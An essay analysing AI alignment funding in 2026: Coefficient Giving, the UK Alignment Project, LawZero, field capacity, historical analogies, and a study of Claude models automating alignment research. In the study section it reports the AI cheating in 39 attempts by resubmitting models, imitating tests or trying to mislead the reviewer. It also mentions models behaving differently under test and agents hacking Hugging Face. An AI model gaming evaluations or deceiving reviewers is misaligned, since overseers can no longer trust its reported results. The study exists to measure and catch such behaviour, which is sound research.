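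In 2026 the closest thing to a crash program in AI alignment is privately funded. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 amount, whereas the NIH budget took five years to double.

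The main objection to fast funding is that it could entrench weak ideas, as it did in the cancer virus program, or reward work that only looks like progress. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether until experiments and Einstein's theory forced them to abandon it. Alignment researchers may not get such a correction in time, because a mistake could first become obvious when someone deploys a dangerous system.

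This objection is strong against putting most of the money into one plan, but weaker against spending more. Rosenblatt's proposal to fund rival ideas partly addresses it. Resolution says it will use its grant either to make progress on alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. Researchers have less reason to exaggerate if their funder values that evidence too.

### Public money so far

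The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a program that another British government agency, ARIA, had announced the year before. By February 2026, new backers had raised the Alignment Project's total to £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The project invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 of them.

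Some of this money is private. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and several philanthropic funders also contributed. One public contribution came from Canada, where the research organisation CIFAR put $1 million into four projects (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

The UK government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026 (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The AI Security Institute now says a similar program is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*).

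In September, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million, roughly six times the Alignment Project's first round. The two governments are each paying about half, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero plans to spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing centre in Canada (LawZero, 2026).

The United States has promised $5 billion for using AI in scientific research (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), but that money is not for alignment.

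Estimates of total alignment funding depend heavily on what counts as alignment. Transformer found only about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight projects in Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants. Open Philanthropy's own figure of $168 million for that year covers a much wider range of work.

### How much could the field absorb?

The Alignment Project's 60 grants averaged £450,000. At that price, £1 billion would pay for about 2,200 projects, nearly three times the 800 applications received. Funding every application would have cost £360 million, and funding the 101 on the shortlist about £45 million.

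These figures show that a government could not spend £1 billion well just by running the same competition with more money, but they are not an upper limit on what the field could use. The competition was open for only six weeks, and a bigger program with a promise of later rounds would attract more people. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* asked only for an expression of interest at first, so the 800 probably included many weak ideas. Nobody outside the institute can tell how many of the roughly 700 that missed the shortlist deserved money.

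The size of each grant matters too. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Resolution, about £120 million at the exchange rate Transformer used. Eight grants of that size would use up about £1 billion. Each organisation can spend much of its grant on computing and salaries, which can easily absorb large sums.

Coefficient Giving's experience suggests that people are scarcer than money. It reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its own growth depends mainly on staff time. The Counterfactual, a blog, went further in 2026, arguing that a field of a few thousand people cannot absorb billions in research funding. It estimates that only 30 to 60 people make grants in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's billion-dollar commitment does not refute that argument, because money can be committed without producing good research.

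### Can AI do the work instead?

If AI systems can do alignment research themselves, a shortage of trained people matters less. The best evidence so far comes from a study in August 2026, done largely at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten known faults in small AI models. The faults included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each fault, the system worked like this:

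1. Four copies of Claude surveyed the research literature.
2. Five more worked in parallel, reading the survey and one another's results. Each chose a method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing how well it worked.
3. Another copy checked the code. It rejected methods that imitated a stronger model or used questions from the tests.
4. If the code passed, the researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
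5. A separate program scored the model on three to five public tests, checked that it had not lost general ability, and posted the result.

The five repeated this for up to 48 hours. The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed. For example, a model that went from 60 to 80 percent had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests by taking a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closed 64 percent of the gap on one test and 16 percent on another would score 32 percent, rather than the 40 percent a simple average would give. A method that made no improvement on one of the tests would score zero overall.

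The system improved the scores for all ten faults. Its top methods also worked on a test it had not been given, and the methods chosen for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues gave the system only one test to improve on, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

They then compared it with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The five AI researchers cost about $4 an hour each, or about $130 in total over that time, not counting the processors for training. The human researchers earned $150 an hour.

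The comparison is biased in the AI's favour because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which must have been lucky. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat it as a direct comparison. More surprisingly, 30 runs that began with a human idea did no better than 30 in which the AI chose its own direction.

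In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and only about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65 percent on an automated test of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the test covered only those ten faults.

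Chen and colleagues also caught the AI cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. It usually resubmitted an unchanged model for another chance at a better score, but sometimes it imitated the tests or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. However, the AI was not trying hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might succeed.

For well-understood faults, trained people may no longer be the main bottleneck in proposing and trying fixes, though people still had to choose the faults and validate the tests. Bowkis and colleagues think the danger is in work that has no reliable test, such as judging what results mean for a more capable system. Training an AI to win human approval on such work can teach it to make the mistakes people are least likely to notice.

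They also worry that many AI-written studies will share the same errors. Suppose each of five tests has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss it only about once in 3,000 cases. If they share one blind spot, all five will miss it in 20 percent of cases, and an assessor who assumes independence will be far too confident that the model is safe.

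Inexpensive AI systems that do research weaken the argument based on the 800 applications, because a government could spend far more on computing without having to find 2,200 teams. But these systems also produce more results for people to judge, so a large program would need to spend much of its money on tests and experienced reviewers.

### Five lessons for a program's design

A program should grow no faster than it can hire, and should plan for the end of the growth. During the NIH doubling, universities expanded as if the increases would continue, which led to a hard landing when they stopped. The Manhattan Project grew even faster and shrank abruptly, yet it reached its goal, because it needed most of its people for only a few years. An alignment program with a short deadline might reasonably copy it, but should then hire experienced people on fixed terms rather than fill universities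 with new doctoral students. Resolution's grant has a useful safeguard in that it provides a base of $108 million and makes another $52 million depend on Resolution's hiring and computing needs.

Shared tools are a good early investment because they can help whichever theory turns out to be right. The cancer virus program's vaccine plan failed, but its supplies helped Baltimore find reverse transcriptase. For alignment, the equivalents include computing time, public tests and access to the insides of models. Even the AI researchers seemed to benefit from sharing. When Chen and colleagues stopped them from reading one another's results, their score on one fault fell from 23 to 17 percent, though this was a single trial. But shared tools can also spread mistakes. The NCI screened drugs in mice with leukemia, which steered its whole search towards drugs for fast-growing cancers. Alignment teams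 could make a similar mistake if they all train their models against the same few tests.

The virus program also let contractors help review one another's contracts, which is the best argument for open review by people without a stake in the result. Such reviewers are hard to find in a small field. Bengio advises the Alignment Project on its research focus, and LawZero is among its grantees. The institute says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, so this overlap is not evidence of favouritism, but it shows how few people there are to choose from. Review can also block good research and delay grants. A panel might have refused the messenger RNA research that DARPA backed at Moderna. Coefficient Giving usually needs only one approval beyond the grant investigator's, and it approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.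 A government could move almost as fast if independent reviewers examined the grants afterwards and published their findings.

Funders should choose measures that nobody can meet without real progress. Five-year cancer survival can rise even if no one lives longer, and an AI model can improve on a test by learning its format. Hidden tests like the one in the Anthropic study make such false gains harder. But a strict measure can also miss real progress. If the government had looked only at the official test, it would have closed the National Ignition Facility years before ignition. Payment on results suits alignment work with a clear test, but other work should not depend on it for funding. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes a compromise used by a smaller fund, which pays up to £200,000 per project in monthly instalments after researchers report on their milestones.

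Finally, a program should fund several approaches. General Groves paid for several routes to the bomb, while the virus program had no good alternative when its assumption failed. The government built the magnetic mirror at Livermore at full size, but a program can keep an approach going at a smaller scale. By this standard, the Alignment Project's 60 modest grants look sensible, and the award to LawZero is riskier. Canada and Germany could limit the risk by releasing the money in stages as Bengio's team shows that its idea works on a small scale.

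Relying on AI systems to do the research could make variety harder to maintain. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98 percent of the methods for one fault used the same basic technique, which came from the existing literature. This did not lower the scores, and runs that explored more widely did no better. But all those runs had a test that showed what worked, and variety is more valuable where no such test exists.

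### Where the analogy fails

The historical cases are a poor guide to alignment in several ways. The most encouraging difference is that alignment experiments can be much faster. ITER's members have waited 20 years for a first experiment, while Chen's AI researchers tried hundreds of methods in days. A funder can therefore drop a bad idea within months instead of committing to it for a decade. This advantage may shrink, because Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when AI systems work on their own for days, which would make each experiment take much longer.

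AI models also change, unlike the deuterium used in fusion research. Companies replace their models within months, and a method that works on one may fail on the next. The closest precedent is SDI, whose engineers had to plan for Soviet missiles that might change before the defence was ready. AI companies also own the best models and decide who can examine them. The AI Security Institute has priority access to some, but most academics have no such access. However, a company can apply a useful result in its next model, whereas a discovery about cancer can take decades to reach patients.

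Success will be harder to observe than in fusion, where researchers can measure energy gain, because alignment means that certain failures do not happen. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If people use it a million times a day, that allows up to about 3,000 failures daily. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not behave better when it recognises a test. Some failures are obvious, as when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, but the lack of an obvious failure is weak evidence of safety.

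Governments chose the deadlines for the moon landing and the cancer cure and could miss them without disaster, but AI companies set the deadline for alignment. Resolution thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and Coefficient Giving is planning for that possibility, although the head of its AI work admits uncertainty. The National Ignition Facility was still useful when it succeeded 19 years late, but alignment research that late might be worthless. This is a good reason to accept more waste than the NIH record would justify.

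But governments can also influence this deadline by regulating the companies. The Counterfactual argues that regulation should come first, since developers can ignore any safety method that the law does not require. It proposes spending billions on media campaigns and lobbying for such laws. Legislation could give researchers more time and make companies use what they find, but lawmakers would still need reliable tests to know what to require.
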